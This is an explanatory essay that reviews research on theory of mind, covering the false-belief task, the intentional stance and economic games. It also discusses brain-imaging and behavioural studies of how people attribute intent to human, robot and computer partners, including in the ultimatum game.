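# Measuring theory of mind in machines, and how people attribute intent to computer and human partners

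## Theory of mind, and why researchers study it with games

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences to explain or predict what they do. A driver uses it when he slows down for a pedestrian who is staring at her phone, because he thinks she hasn't noticed the car. Psychologists first studied the ability in apes and young children. Researchers now also study whether people attribute beliefs and intentions to computer partners, and whether computers can infer the mental states of others.

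The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They used it to mean that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes a plainer version of the question that Premack gave later: does the ape look at another individual and wonder, "What does he really want? What does he believe?"

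Premack and Woodruff's test of a chimpanzee named Sarah shows why theory of mind is hard to demonstrate. Sarah watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. A correct choice could mean that she understood what the actor wanted and knew, but there are other explanations. She might have matched the objects in the photograph to those on the tape, or recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. She might also have imagined herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would do, without considering what he knew. Premack and Woodruff proposed to check for this last possibility by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices stayed the same whoever was on the screen, she was probably considering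 only what she would do herself. Experiments with human and computer partners similarly keep the situation the same and change who is in it.

Mentalizing is often used as a synonym for theory of mind. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, use the two terms interchangeably with "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It helps to distinguish theory of mind, the ability, from mentalizing, the use of that ability on a particular occasion, such as the sixth round of a game, because an adult who has the ability may not bother to use it with a computer partner. Mentalizing is also narrower than fellow feeling. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* describes it as "cold cognition" about a partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, and contrasts it with mirroring,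 in which a person simulates the partner's movements and emotions.

### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind is a story about two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket, even though the chocolate is now in the box. The task depends on this mismatch, for a reason that *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces to Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper. If Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, a child could predict where Sally will look just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what Sally believes. Once Anne has moved it, the same method gives the wrong answer, the box. The intended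 interpretation is that a child who answers "the basket" understands that people act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. Experimenters usually add a control question about where the chocolate really is, to catch children who have lost track of the story.

Wimmer and Perner built the first task of this kind in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it into the Sally and Anne version so that they could give it to children with autism. Their version became the standard one, although psychologists dispute how much a pass or a failure shows.

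### Machines as minds to read, and as readers

Put a computer into this picture and there are two quite different things to ask about it.

One question is whether people treat the machine as something with a mind, which researchers study by collecting data about the people. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled studies of this kind, all comparing human partners with artificial ones that performed the task equally well. The responses they tracked included agency attribution, which is how far people credit a partner with the capacity to act intentionally.

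The other question is whether the machine can work out what people believe and want. Here the machine is being tested, as the child was in the Sally and Anne task. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how that task became a test for language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. Researchers came to equate passing the task with attributing a false belief, and attributing a false belief with having a theory of mind.

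In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play hide-and-seek against programs, some of which kept a running estimate of how the person was choosing, called an opponent model. A game like this can raise two separate questions, whether the program's estimate amounts to mind-reading and whether the person credits the program with intentions. Someone might see cunning in a program that picks at random, or see no intent in one that is modelling her closely.

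### Why games

Frith and Singer call tasks like the Sally story "off-line" because the participant interprets other people's dealings without taking part in them. In a game, by contrast, the participant's earnings depend on her partner's choice as well as her own, so she has to predict that choice to earn the most, as Lee and Harris (2013) point out in *How social cognition can inform social decision making*.

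*Neural correlates of economic game playing* (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008) describes a method in which researchers assign people to the players' roles, let them choose, and pay them according to the outcome. A wrong idea about the other player can then lose participants money, which a wrong answer on a questionnaire usually doesn't. The method assumes that people prefer more money to less and that the reward outweighs the effort of deciding, though the second assumption is less safe than the first when the prize is a few pounds.

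The third attraction, and the most important for comparing people with machines, is that an experimenter can fix how the partner plays, or have a program make the moves, and vary only the partner label. The label is what participants are told about the partner, whoever really makes the moves. Some are told they are playing a person and others a computer. If the rules, payoffs and moves are the same, any difference in behaviour has to come from what participants believe about the partner. Lee and Harris argue that computers suit this comparison because, like people, they can act towards a player and register the player's choices. In 2013, they took it for granted that a computer has no mental states.

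Sakaiya, Shiraito and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions*, used a fuller version of the design, varying the partner's identity (human or computer) separately from its strategy (random moves, or a rule that responds to what the participant does). A researcher can then distinguish the effect of who the partner is supposed to be from the effect of how it plays, by comparing two labels on the same strategy or two strategies under the same label.

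Participants have to believe the label given to their opponent, and laboratories achieve this in different ways. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, introduced each participant to a supposed opponent, a confederate who stayed anonymous, and then let an algorithm make that opponent's moves. Devaine and colleagues worked in a laboratory that forbids deceptive instructions. They seated participants together in one room and told them they would play "against four different players", which left them to draw the wrong conclusion about who those players were. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, told participants the truth, which was that their opponents were other students in one task and the language models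 ChatGPT and Claude in another. When labels are truthful, the real opponents differ too, but this does little harm in their design because participants saw no opponent's move until the whole experiment was over.

In a game, a player who is thinking about her partner is also trying to win money, planning ahead and perhaps caring about fairness. According to *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation*, these are hard to separate in someone who is directly involved. One remedy the paper suggests is to study an onlooker, who watches two others play and decides whether to punish one of them. The onlooker still has to work out what the players intended, but is less involved than they are, and involvement is part of what made games attractive to researchers.

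### The rules of seven games

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie gives both 0. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time, and this player doesn't need theory of mind. Predicting the opponent's choices helps only if the opponent departs from this strategy. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round.

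Hide-and-seek reduces the same contest to two options. The hider goes behind a wall or a tree, and the seeker picks one of them. If the seeker is right, the seeker gets 1 and the hider 0; otherwise the hider gets 1 and the seeker 0. The game converts easily into a task with no partner. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* replaces the wall and the tree with two slot machines, one of which wins on each trial, so the player faces the same kind of choice but has no one to outguess.

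The inspection game is a contest between an employee, who works or shirks, and an employer, who inspects or doesn't. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the employee gets 1 for working, 2 for shirking unnoticed and 0 for shirking when the employer inspects. Shirking therefore pays better on average whenever the employee expects an inspection less than half the time. Inspections cost the employer something, so the employer wants to inspect only when the employee is shirking. Hsieh and colleagues simplified the employee's payoffs to 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise.

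In the prisoner's dilemma, players also have a reason to cooperate. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 3 points instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1 point, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A player who cares only about her own points and plays once doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Prediction matters when the game repeats, because defecting now may lead the other player to defect later. It also matters to a player who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator but hates being exploited.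 Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

A public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. It is a type of social dilemma, which Gintis (2005) defines as a game in which a player's cooperation benefits everyone else, but a purely self-regarding player always defects. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to her. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps her $10 while the other three contribute everything, the pot of $30 becomes $60 and each player receives $15, so she ends up with $25 and the others with $15.

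In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, and a responder then accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts an offer of $2, the proposer keeps $8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who counted on that would offer very little. But a proposer who suspects that the responder may find $2 insulting has to think about how the offer will look to the responder, and Frith and Singer take this as a clear case of mentalizing. In the dictator game, often run alongside the ultimatum game, the responder cannot refuse, so the proposer doesn't have to worry about rejection.

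In the guessing game, which economists call the p-beauty contest, each player chooses a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average wins. Barak and Costa-Gomes's main version has three players, a p of 2/3 and a £3 prize. If the guesses are 50, 33 and 22, the average is 35, the target is about 23.3, and 22 wins.

Players who reason about each other guess lower numbers. The target can never exceed two thirds of 100, so nobody has a good reason to guess above 66. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 44, and with whole numbers, eleven such steps lead to zero. Everyone choosing zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. With two players, zero never loses because the lower number is always closer to the target, but with three players it can lose. If the others choose 10 and 100,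 a guess of 0 puts the target at about 24 and the player who chose 10 wins, whereas a guess of 20 would have beaten them both. A player in the three-person game therefore needs to estimate how far the others will carry the reasoning, and that estimate may differ for students and ChatGPT.

### Order of belief

The order of a belief is the number of minds nested in it. Suppose a seeker is choosing between the wall and the tree. "She thinks the tree is the better hiding place" is a first-order belief, and a seeker who holds it will look at the tree. "She thinks that I think she'll choose the tree" is second order, and a seeker who holds it will look at the wall instead. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" and remark that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

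Researchers who build mathematical models of players often start counting one step earlier, from the player's own belief. Devaine and colleagues use "second-order belief" for a player's belief about what the opponent predicts she will do next. This involves only one mind besides her own, so it is first order on the count above. In the model that Hsieh and colleagues fitted to the inspection game, the "first-order" part only tracks how often the opponent picks each option, which doesn't require thinking about the opponent's mind.

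## What a comparison of human and computer opponents compares

A seeker can predict the hider by counting how often he has gone behind the tree, or by asking what he wants and what he expects her to do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. Brain-imaging researchers later borrowed one of them, the intentional stance, to describe what people do when they play against a person and supposedly don't do when they play against a computer, although Dennett's main example was a computer.

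### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett imagined someone playing chess against a machine and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would use the state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the effects of her move through the circuits to the machine's reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

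From the design stance, she would ignore the hardware and rely on how the computer's makers meant it to work. If she had the program, she could work out the computer's reply by following the instructions, and she would be right as long as nothing malfunctioned. People predict what typewriters and matches will do in the same way. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

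That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the machine is rational. She works out what information it has, such as the position of the pieces and perhaps her own weakness for trading knights for bishops. She also works out its goals, such as winning pieces and reaching checkmate, and their relative weights. Then she looks for the most reasonable move, given that information and those goals, and predicts that the machine will make it. The prediction can fail if the program has a design weakness, if she has misjudged what information it has, or if she isn't good enough at chess to find the best move herself.

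Dennett thought it was beside the point whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player who talks instead about its stored information and goal settings will make the same predictions. "The decision to adopt the strategy is pragmatic", he wrote. The same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. The intentional stance applies to people, animals and aliens on the same terms. If a person is too unpredictable for this to work, others stop predicting him from his reasons and rely on patterns in his behaviour, which is closer to the design stance.

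Almost anything can be described in this way, so it helps to know when the description is worth giving. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett discusses Dennett's example of a thermostat, described as closing a switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65 and thinks the switch will achieve this. Bennett suggests looking for behaviour that a mechanical account would treat as a set of unrelated cases, and calls this the unity condition. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, each with its own sensory trigger. Saying that it wants food shows what these have in common, which physiology alone is unlikely to reveal. A simple thermostat has only one way of warming the room, so a description of its mechanism leaves out very little.

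On Dennett's account, the intentional stance applies equally well to a computer and a person who both play well. A player can take the stance towards a computer without believing that it has any purpose of its own. Believing that it does have one is attribution of intent, so showing that players take the stance doesn't show that they attribute intent.

### The first scans

Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, had volunteers play rock-paper-scissors in a PET scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain with a radioactive tracer. The volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter in one condition and a computer in the other, but during scanning the opponent's moves were random in both. Only the anterior paracingulate cortex was more active when volunteers believed they were playing the experimenter. This region is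 part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. Several earlier studies of mentalizing had pointed to the same region, and Gallagher and colleagues linked it specifically to the intentional stance.

According to Frith, who had worked on the experiment, and Singer, all the players said afterwards that the two opponents felt distinctly different. They described the human as a rational agent with beliefs and intentions, and the computer as something that behaved according to a prior design, which is close to Dennett's contrast between the intentional and design stances. The players also felt under much greater time pressure against the computer, which Frith and Singer take as a sign that the human was not simply the harder opponent.

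Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, asked whether the effect grows as the partner becomes more like a person. They used fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to scan 20 young men playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each man had four partners: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized robot called BARTHOC Jr. with a face and five-fingered hands, and another man. Before the scan, each participant sat at a table with all four partners, his laptop joined to theirs by a fake cable, and watched the robots and the man press their keys. Every partner's choices were in fact random, but none of the 20 participants saw through the set-up.

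The payoffs differed from those of a standard prisoner's dilemma because players could not earn more points by defecting. Two cooperators earned 20 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. If only one player defected, the defector got 20 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers restored the incentive to defect by telling participants to win each series as well as reach a high score, since a player could get ahead of a partner only by defecting. The men defected in about 60% of rounds, whoever they thought they were playing.

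The men's choices didn't depend on the partner, but activity in their medial frontal cortex and right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area above and behind the ear, rose from the computer to the Lego arms, the humanoid robot and the man. Krach and colleagues concluded that the more human a partner seems, the more people model its "mind". But the men also reported having more fun as the partners became more human, so the same order would be expected if the activity reflected enjoyment. Even playing against the computer produced more activity around the right TPJ than a control task of pressing two buttons in turn.

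Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues pointed out in *How do we think machines think?* (2012) that nobody had told those 20 men that either robot had a particular kind of intelligence. In their own experiment, they did tell participants about the robot's supposed intelligence. They scanned 19 male students, and analysed the data from 18, while the students played rock-paper-scissors against three opponents: the experimenter, a small humanoid robot supposedly running an artificial intelligence that took account of earlier games in order to win, and a computer that picked at random. They advised the students to look for a strategy against the experimenter and the robot, and explained that no strategy could beat the computer.

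Short videos showed the opponent before and after each round of five games. The experimenter reacted with an emotional expression, the robot raised or dropped its arms, and the computer displayed its score. The students thought the videos were live, but the researchers had recorded them beforehand and scripted the results so that wins and losses were the same against every opponent.

The medial prefrontal cortex and the right TPJ were more active when the students played against the experimenter than when they played against the random computer. Neither region was reliably more active against the robot than against the random computer. In areas that handle attention, memory and planning, activity against the robot fell between the levels for the other two opponents. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that the students had not taken an intentional stance towards the robot and that the mentalizing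 regions respond only to mental states, not computational ones.

Chaminade and colleagues took Dennett to hold that an artificial intelligence can never be intentional, however complex its computations. That is hard to reconcile with his example of the chess computer, because an opponent that uses information about earlier games to win is just the kind for which he recommended the intentional stance. The students may still have failed to take that stance, but this would be a fact about students in 2012, not about which opponents qualify. Chaminade and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that laymen either had no clear idea of how an artificial intelligence works or had such different ideas that the group average showed no consistent pattern.

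### Separating the human from the opponent who tries to win

In most of these comparisons, the human opponent differed from the computer both in being a person and in trying to win. The human in Gallagher and colleagues' experiment could try to outwit the player, while the computer, according to Frith and Singer, supposedly applied simple rules to the player's last move. (Players had some actual experience of a rule-bound opponent, because only 10 of the 30 trials in each run were random, as Chaminade and colleagues report.) Frith and Singer also describe an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, in which the computer supposedly chose at random. When brain activity rises against the human, one can't tell which of the two differences caused it.

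Chaminade and colleagues' robot was a step towards separating being human from trying to win, because it supposedly played to win but wasn't human. There was still no human opponent who wasn't trying to win. Abu-Akel and three co-workers added one in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*. They told 24 students at the University of Birmingham, 19 of them women, that they would play rock-paper-scissors against four opponents.

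| | Tries to win | Follows a script |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A professional rock-paper-scissors player | A person giving predetermined responses |
| Computer | "AIRPS", a program that analyses the participant's strategy | A program giving predetermined responses |

Each student played 50 rounds against each of four opponents, in blocks of ten, and on-screen instructions before each block identified the next opponent. A program chose all the opponents' moves at random. To make the supposedly human opponents more convincing, it failed to respond in 3% of their rounds. The highest scorer would win £10. In interviews afterwards, no student doubted who the opponents were. The students had won about equally often against all four.

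This design let the researchers test the effects of intention and humanness separately. Opponents that supposedly tried to win, whether human or computer, produced more activity than scripted ones in the TPJ on both sides of the brain, the anterior paracingulate cortex, the right temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe) and the precuneus (on the inner surface, towards the back). These regions make up most of the mentalizing network. Human opponents, scripted or not, produced more activity than computers only in the right TPJ and the anterior paracingulate cortex.

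In the scanner, the students also read short stories about either a character with a false belief or something like an old photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated representation, but only a belief is in somebody's mind, so regions that respond more to the false-belief stories should be ones that deal with minds. These regions overlapped with the ones that responded to opponents who tried to win, in the TPJ on both sides and in the paracingulate cortex.

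Of these experiments, this one best supports Dennett's version of the stance, in which the opponent's way of deciding is what counts. It also means that some of what Gallagher and colleagues saw earlier may have been a response to an opponent with a strategy, and a computer with a strategy could have produced the same response.

The researchers also tested whether intention matters more in a human. If people reserve mentalizing for humans, the professional player should have produced an extra large response in the mentalizing network, but it didn't. The effect of one factor depended on the other only in the left frontal pole, near the front of the brain, which was more active for the unusual pairings (the strategic computer and the scripted human) than for the expected ones. The researchers suggest that people take the intentional stance towards humans by default and some other stance towards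 computers, and that this region helps to override the default. The scan alone doesn't establish this, and they mention that the activity may instead reflect an effort not to copy the opponent's last move.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of intention than for the effect of humanness. Each effect was measured with a Z value, which is roughly how many standard errors the result lies from zero. For opponents who tried to win, the values peaked between 3.9 and 5.2, depending on the region. For human opponents compared with computers, the two peaks were 3.3 and 3.4. The researchers used a threshold of 2.3 for activity in the game and 3.6 for activity in the stories. If they had used 3.6 for the game too, the effect of humanness would have disappeared, but the effect of intention would still have had a peak above the threshold in every region.

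The Birmingham result for intention is in some tension with Chaminade and colleagues' finding that a robot with a strategy didn't engage the mentalizing regions. The statistics may explain part of this. Chaminade and colleagues used a strict threshold for the whole brain, and a non-significant difference in 18 people doesn't show that the robot and the random computer had the same effect. The Birmingham result averages over the human and the computer, so the human pair could have contributed more than half of it. The test for dependence between the factors should detect that, but with 24 participants it could easily miss a moderate difference.

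### Sociable robots

If intention can raise activity without a human body, perhaps other features can as well. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, scanned 42 men playing rock-paper-scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a "mechanoid" robot and a computer. The mechanoid had a forklift instead of arms, and its only human-like feature was a pair of expressive eyes, but its designers had given it lively reactions. In one video of a defeat, it displayed a pout, slammed its forklift on the table and drove in circles, while the humanoid lowered its arms and shook its head.

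In line with Krach and colleagues' finding, Jastrzab and colleagues preregistered the prediction that activity would rise from the computer to the mechanoid, the humanoid and then the human. It did so in the TPJ on both sides and in some neighbouring and frontal areas, but not in all the regions they had specified in advance. Participants, however, rated the mechanoid as more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. When the researchers swapped the two robots in the predicted order, so that it followed sociability instead of looks, the trend became somewhat stronger.

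They conclude that how social a partner seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks. The swap was exploratory, and direct comparisons between the robots showed no significant difference in the mentalizing regions, so a safer conclusion is that sociability orders the four opponents at least as well as looks do. Even this complicates Krach and colleagues' interpretation, because fun and humanness rose together in their experiment.

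Other results don't fit a simple ranking of the opponents. In the part of the right TPJ that Jastrzab and colleagues had marked out, the response to the human differed from the response to either robot but not from the response to the computer, which supposedly played at random. A search of the whole brain, however, did find a difference between human and computer around the TPJ. Participants also rated their own strategies as equally effective against all the opponents, although they had been clearly told that the computer played at random and the others were trying to win.

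### Is a computer a neutral control?

Subtracting the computer condition from the human condition isolates mentalizing only if people don't mentalize about the computer. If they do to some extent, the subtraction removes that part of the response and makes mentalizing look weaker, or more specific to human opponents, than it is.

Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, looked for signs of this in behaviour. Their 41 male participants played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents: a human, a computer and a roulette. The participant moved first in each round. The same algorithm controlled all three opponents, answering cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time. Participants saw a picture of each opponent but were not told how it decided.

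Participants cooperated 38% more often with the human and 41% more often with the computer than with the roulette. Their cooperation with the human and with the computer did not differ significantly. Cogoni and colleagues infer that people strongly anthropomorphise the computer, and suggest the roulette as a better non-social control than the computer.

The suggestion is a stronger claim than the inference. Someone who thinks programmers have made the computer return cooperation has a good reason to cooperate with it, and needs only the design stance to see this. A roulette wheel can't return cooperation, so there's no point in cooperating with it. The participants didn't treat the computer as a chance device, but they may have treated it as responsive without crediting it with intentions.

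The control condition can also have no opponent. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, argue that comparisons between types of opponent lack a proper control. They also think that Chaminade and colleagues had too few trials, at 21 per opponent (each a round of five games). They analysed data from 46 adults, who each did about 140 trials of rock-paper-scissors against a supposed human and about 140 of a task in which they picked out a shape the experimenter had named beforehand. The game produced more activity than the other task in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and areas around the TPJ on both sides.

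Zheltyakova and colleagues also looked for signs of mentalizing in the players' moves, even though they had fixed the wins and losses in advance and no strategy could change them. Participants repeated their previous move 27% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random play. After a win they repeated it only 26% of the time, the opposite of what simple learning from reward would predict. The researchers read this as a sign that players expected the opponent to notice a winning move and counter it. That may be right, but people also avoid repetition when asked to make up a random sequence without an opponent, so the moves alone can't show whether the players were mentalizing.

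The shape task avoids the problem of the half-social computer, but it differs from the game in several other ways. Participants got nearly every shape right but won only a third of the games, so the game also involved uncertainty, disappointment and a search for patterns. Zheltyakova and colleagues accept that the gaming context and the look of the screen could explain part of their result. Because no participant played a computer, we also can't tell from the result whether a computer opponent would have engaged these regions less.

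Even lying still in the scanner isn't a neutral condition. Zheltyakova and colleagues found that the game raised activity in the mentalizing regions above its resting level, but Jastrzab and colleagues mostly found no such increase, even against the human opponent. One explanation they offer is that people with nothing to do let their minds wander, often to other people, so rest may involve as much mentalizing as the game.

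### From brain activity to attribution of intent

In all these experiments the researchers infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is weaker the more often the region is active for other reasons. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a region is active in 80% of tasks that require mentalizing and 30% of tasks that don't. Someone who thought mentalizing was as likely as not before the scan should, on seeing the region active, raise that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the region were active in 70% of the other tasks, the probability should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

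The mentalizing regions are also active in other tasks. According to *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, part of the TPJ may redirect attention, and the left TPJ processes differences in perspective whether or not they involve a mind. Chaminade and colleagues note that the precuneus helps retrieve images from memory, which is useful for remembering recent moves in rock-paper-scissors. They think their participants were more involved in the game when playing a person, perhaps because dealing with people is rewarding in itself. Krach and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that people may use the mentalizing regions to reason about the hidden states of any system, human or not. In that case, activity in these regions during play against a computer would show that the player is trying to work out a hidden process, but it would not be evidence that the player believes the computer has a mind.

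The crossed design separates humanness from intention but still confounds intention with skill, so even its results are open to this kind of explanation. Its strategic opponents were a professional and a program that analyses its opponent's play, while the scripted ones had no skill. A student who thinks she is facing a professional will probably concentrate harder, remember more of the previous moves and worry more about being predictable.

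Defenders of the inference can reply that the moves were random under every label, so the opponent's play can't explain the result. But the label itself could still have changed players' effort or interest. Defenders can also point to the reports from 2002, in which players described the human as an agent with beliefs and said they felt more time pressure against the computer. If the paracingulate cortex simply tracked strain, it should have been more active against the computer.

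The overlap with the false-belief stories is a better argument than either of these. The stories have no opponent and no score, so competitive effort can't explain why they engage the same regions. But overlap on a scan doesn't prove that the tasks share a process. Frith and Singer make this point about a different system, the regions that are active both when people act and when they watch others act. Such a region might contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for each task, that a scanner would show as a single patch.

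Many of these conclusions rely partly on finding no effect, which is less reliable in small samples. Gallagher and colleagues found an effect in only one region, Chaminade and colleagues found that mentalizing regions responded only to the human, and in the Birmingham study humanness engaged only part of the network. With around 20 participants, researchers can detect large effects but will miss many smaller ones, so their positive findings deserve more trust than their null results. The samples were also narrow, since Krach, Chaminade and Jastrzab and their colleagues all scanned only men, most of them in their twenties or younger.

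Even if the activity does reflect mentalizing, that alone does not show that participants attribute intent to the computer. Krach and colleagues make this inference when they argue that humans implicitly ascribe mental states to machines, though on a lower level. It needs a separate argument because people can reason about a computer's goals without believing that it has any. Dennett's chess player thinks hard about what the computer knows and wants because that is the best way to predict its moves, and she may be quite sure that it has no mind. To find out which participants are like her, an experimenter would have to ask them or find some choice that depends on crediting the opponent with a purpose. It would also help to separate trying from skill by adding two more opponents, a beginner who badly wants to win and a script that an expert wrote.

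## Intent as a reason to reject an unfair offer

A responder's refusal of an unfair offer in the ultimatum game may reveal whether she attributes intent to the proposer. Refusing costs her money, so she needs a reason to do it, and the reason may be that she thinks the proposer treated her badly on purpose.

A proposer intends an unfair offer, in the sense that matters for blame, if he could have made a different one and chose this one. Intent is separate from whether the outcome is bad. Someone who gets $2 out of $10 from a roulette wheel is as badly off as someone who gets $2 from a greedy proposer, but the wheel didn't choose the amount. A proposer who can offer only $2 under the rules isn't to blame either.

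### What a dislike of the outcome predicts

People might refuse low offers simply because they dislike getting less than someone else. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed this dislike as a formula in 1999. When a responder gets less than the other player, she values the split at her own money minus *a* times the difference, where *a* measures how much getting less bothers her. If she accepts 2 out of 10, the other player gets 8, which is 6 more, so the split is worth 2 − 6*a* to her. If she refuses, both get nothing, which is worth 0. She therefore refuses when *a* is greater than 1/3.

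An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 4*a*, so only people with an *a* above 3/4 refuse it, while an offer of 1 is worth 1 − 8*a*, so everyone with an *a* above 1/8 refuses it. More people should therefore refuse worse offers, and they do. But the formula does not include how the split came about, so a responder whose *a* is 0.5 should refuse an 8:2 split whether a person or a random device proposed it. If she refuses the person's offer and accepts the device's, she must care about something other than the outcome.

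A comparison of human and computer proposers supports this inference only if another person keeps the 8 in both cases. If the 8 goes back to the experimenter when a computer proposes the split, no other player gets more than the responder, and the formula predicts that she will accept however large her *a* is.

### Offers from people, computers and random devices

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, compared offers from a human proposer with offers from a random device. In both cases, another participant kept the rest of the money. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and they were willing to accept less from the device. A dislike of getting less than the other participant can't explain the difference, because the same offer left the same gap between them in both cases.

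A responder may accept a poor result from a wheel because the wheel has no intent, or because she had the same chance as the other player of getting the larger share. *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009) describes an experiment in which people found the unequal results of a fair lottery roughly as acceptable as a fair outcome. Using a wheel that favoured the other player would separate the two explanations, although responders might then blame whoever had rigged it.

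Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, compared human and computer proposers. Each of 19 participants met ten people and then had their brain scanned during 30 rounds. In ten rounds the proposer was supposedly one of those people, a different one each time, and in another ten it was a computer. In the remaining ten, participants received money for pressing a button. The researchers had fixed the human and computer offers beforehand so that both sets were the same: five offers of 5:5, one of 7:3, two of 8:2 and two of 9:1.

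Participants accepted every equal split. When they thought a person had made the offer, they refused about half of the 8:2 offers and about 60% of the 9:1 offers. The published test statistics imply that they refused 6 of the computer's 38 offers of 8:2 (16%) and 13 of its 38 offers of 9:1 (34%). The tests treat the 38 decisions as independent, but each participant made two of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values of 0.003 and 0.02 suggest.

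The anterior insula, a region that responds to pain, hunger and disgust, was more active when an unfair offer came from a person than when the same offer came from the computer. Participants with more activity there refused more unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues conclude that people react more emotionally to unfairness from a human. That would fit with participants blaming the human proposer, but a person can be angry about an offer without having considered what else the proposer could have done.

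The paper doesn't mention anyone who would receive the computer's share. If participants assumed that nobody would, a dislike of getting less than someone else could explain why they accepted more of the computer's offers, but not why they still refused a third of its 9:1 offers. Some participants may have compared themselves with the machine anyway, or cared so little about $1 that they were willing to refuse on principle.

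*Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* reports a similar pattern for offers of equal value. Participants were more likely to refuse $10 in five-cent coins when the other player kept $10 in $2 coins than when both players got five-cent coins. They refused the inferior coins more often when a person had proposed the split than when a computer had, but again some refused the computer's offer too.

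### What else the proposer could have offered

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested the role of intent without using a computer. In their version of the game, often called the mini-ultimatum game, a human proposer chooses between two splits and the responder sees both. An 8:2 offer looks greedy if the proposer could have offered 5:5, but not if the only other option was also 8:2. Responders refused 8:2 offers at different rates depending on the alternative, even though the proposer was always a person and the split was the same.

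Falk and colleagues found that only models combining intentions with a concern for the distribution of money fit their data. Some responders refused 8:2 even when the proposer had no choice, which intentions alone can't explain, and refusals also depended on the proposer's alternatives, which the distribution alone can't explain. The effect of the alternatives is better evidence for intent than the gap between people and computers, because the proposer is always human and always keeps the money. It isn't conclusive, since seeing a 5:5 option may also make a responder more disappointed with getting 2. A random device that picked between the same two splits would cause the same disappointment without any intent.

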